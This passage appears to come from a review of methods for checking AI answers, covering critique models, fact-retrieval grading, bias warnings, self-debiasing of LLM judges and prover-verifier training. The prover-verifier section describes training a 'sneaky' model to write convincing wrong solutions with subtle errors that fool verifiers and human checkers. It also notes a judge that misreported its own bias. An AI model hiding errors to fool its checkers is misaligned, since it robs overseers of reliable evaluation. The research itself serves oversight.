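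The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had objected to. Invented problems could also have misled the second raters, so the comparison doesn't show that their ratings were more accurate.

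The reliability of a critic's objections also depends on what share of the answers are right. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half the answers are right, 80% of its objections are to wrong answers. If 90% are right, that share falls to 31%, and an evaluator who trusted every objection would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

LLM judges can use retrieved facts instead of a critique. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader called FactForm for short factual answers. Such questions usually come with a list of accepted answers, but the list may be incomplete or out of date. FactForm works in three steps:

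1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question, and writes a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer, so the answer can't influence which evidence it finds.
2. The judge fills in a fixed form. It records whether the answer commits to a claim, matches the accepted answers, agrees with the note and contains a serious error.
3. A program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1. A match with the accepted answers normally counts as correct. Otherwise the note decides, and the judge's own knowledge matters only if the note doesn't settle the question.

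Feng and colleagues tested it on 384 answers that people had checked against the facts, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge:

| Grader | Mean score for wrong answers | Mean shortfall from 1 for right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge with accepted answers | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| Five-point judge with accepted answers | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

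FactForm had a higher AUROC, meaning it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. But it scored wrong answers no lower than the five-point judge did, and higher than the yes-or-no judge did. Its main benefit was that it credited right answers that were missing from the accepted list.

FactForm also cost about $0.0034 per answer, four times as much as an ordinary judge, and a badly worded note could support a wrong answer. When GPT-6.1 Terra was the judge, FactForm's average error was no lower than the other graders'. The study didn't vary how answers were presented, so it offers only indirect evidence that facts make judges rely less on style. Reference solutions and marking schemes for proofs work on the same principle.

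### Telling a judge about its biases

Changing a judge's instructions takes much less work than retrieving evidence. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on three LLM judges. The first warned the judge about a particular bias before it chose between two answers. The second, self-debiasing, had the judge choose first, then check its choice for signs of that bias and decide again. The table shows how often the judges picked the right answer.

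| Judge | Feature | No help | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fake authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | Confident wording | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fake authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Confident wording | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
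| | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Fake authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| | Confident wording | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, including three biases not shown here. Some gains were tiny, and with 500 examples per test, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Warnings worked best against fake authority (invented citations and scholarly jargon) but didn't reduce the bias from formatting.

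In tests with fake citations, Claude chose the wrong answer 106 times without help. Warnings corrected 62 of these choices, while self-debiasing corrected only 28. When Claude reviewed its choice, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim was false, but still called its judgement unbiased.

The test design makes these gains hard to interpret. In the tests of authority, confidence and formatting, the researchers always added the feature to the wrong answer. A judge that always chose the answer without citations would score 100% on the authority test. Judges could therefore have learned to distrust the feature itself, though they couldn't have become stricter overall, because they had to pick one of two answers. Distrusting citations would make them less accurate wherever citations are a valid sign of a correct answer. Repeating the test with citations on the right answers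 would show whether judges had learned to do this.

Self-debiasing also worked less well against some features when the instruction didn't name the bias. With a general instruction to consider "any systematic bias", Claude's gain on fake authority fell from 5.6 points to 2.0, and its gain on length from 4.6 points to 0.8. A small model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases was unreliable on new ones. Its feedback lowered the judges' accuracy in five of nine tests.

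Warnings can help people too, as they helped the physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1 in the trial described earlier.

### Training models to write answers that are easy to check

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its working harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model this way on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

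Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to be both correct and easy to check. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were right. The larger model, the prover, received one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role it had to write a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role a convincing wrong one. If V′ is the amount by which a solution's verifier score exceeds the average for that problem and role, the reward was

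$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so old tricks tended to stop working. The helpful prover couldn't rely on a convincing style alone, because the sneaky prover could copy it.

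By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged solutions from before any of this training. The main results from contractors combine right and wrong solutions, so they don't show whether contractors accepted fewer wrong ones. The model also became more accurate, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives its accuracy as 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone.

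The method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gave 9 times 5 as 36. A later one had correct arithmetic but took Shawna to be five times as old as Aliya, so the reader had to compare it with the question to find the error. Contractors became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study may have been flawed.

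Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solved the problem, and a "translator" rewrote the solution in a form that was easy to check, without changing the answer. With Llama 2 7B, an old model, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained for both goals reached only 22.3%. The translator also kept the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found those errors easier to spot after translation, so it isn't clear that their method helps human graders.

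Developers can also retrain the judge, as researchers did to make reward models less fond of jargon.

### Benefits, costs and side effects

None of these studies clearly shows that a remedy made people accept fewer wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. The two-sided explanation comes closest, but its effect could have been due to chance. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the benefits below can't be compared.

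| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | Wrong answers accepted fell from 54% to 47% in one study, and accuracy rose when the model was wrong in another | Extra text to generate and read | Less accurate probabilities when the model was usually right |
| AI-written research questions | None overall | More to read during 20 minutes of research | Less movement towards right answers |
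| AI-written critiques | More bugs found | Training a critic and reviewing its comments | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
| Grading against retrieved facts | Right answers lost about half as much credit as with a five-point judge | About four times the price of an ordinary LLM judge | Bad notes can support wrong answers |
| Warning an LLM judge | Accuracy rose by 12 to 24 points against fake authority | A few extra words in the prompt | Possible distrust of valid citations |
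| Self-debiasing | Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points against fake authority | At least one more model call per verdict | Possible distrust of valid citations |
| Training for easy checking | People judged solutions as accurately as before training | About half of the possible accuracy gain | A model that can write subtle errors |
| Retraining reward models | Preference for jargon fell by 26 points | New training pairs | Possible penalty for necessary technical terms |
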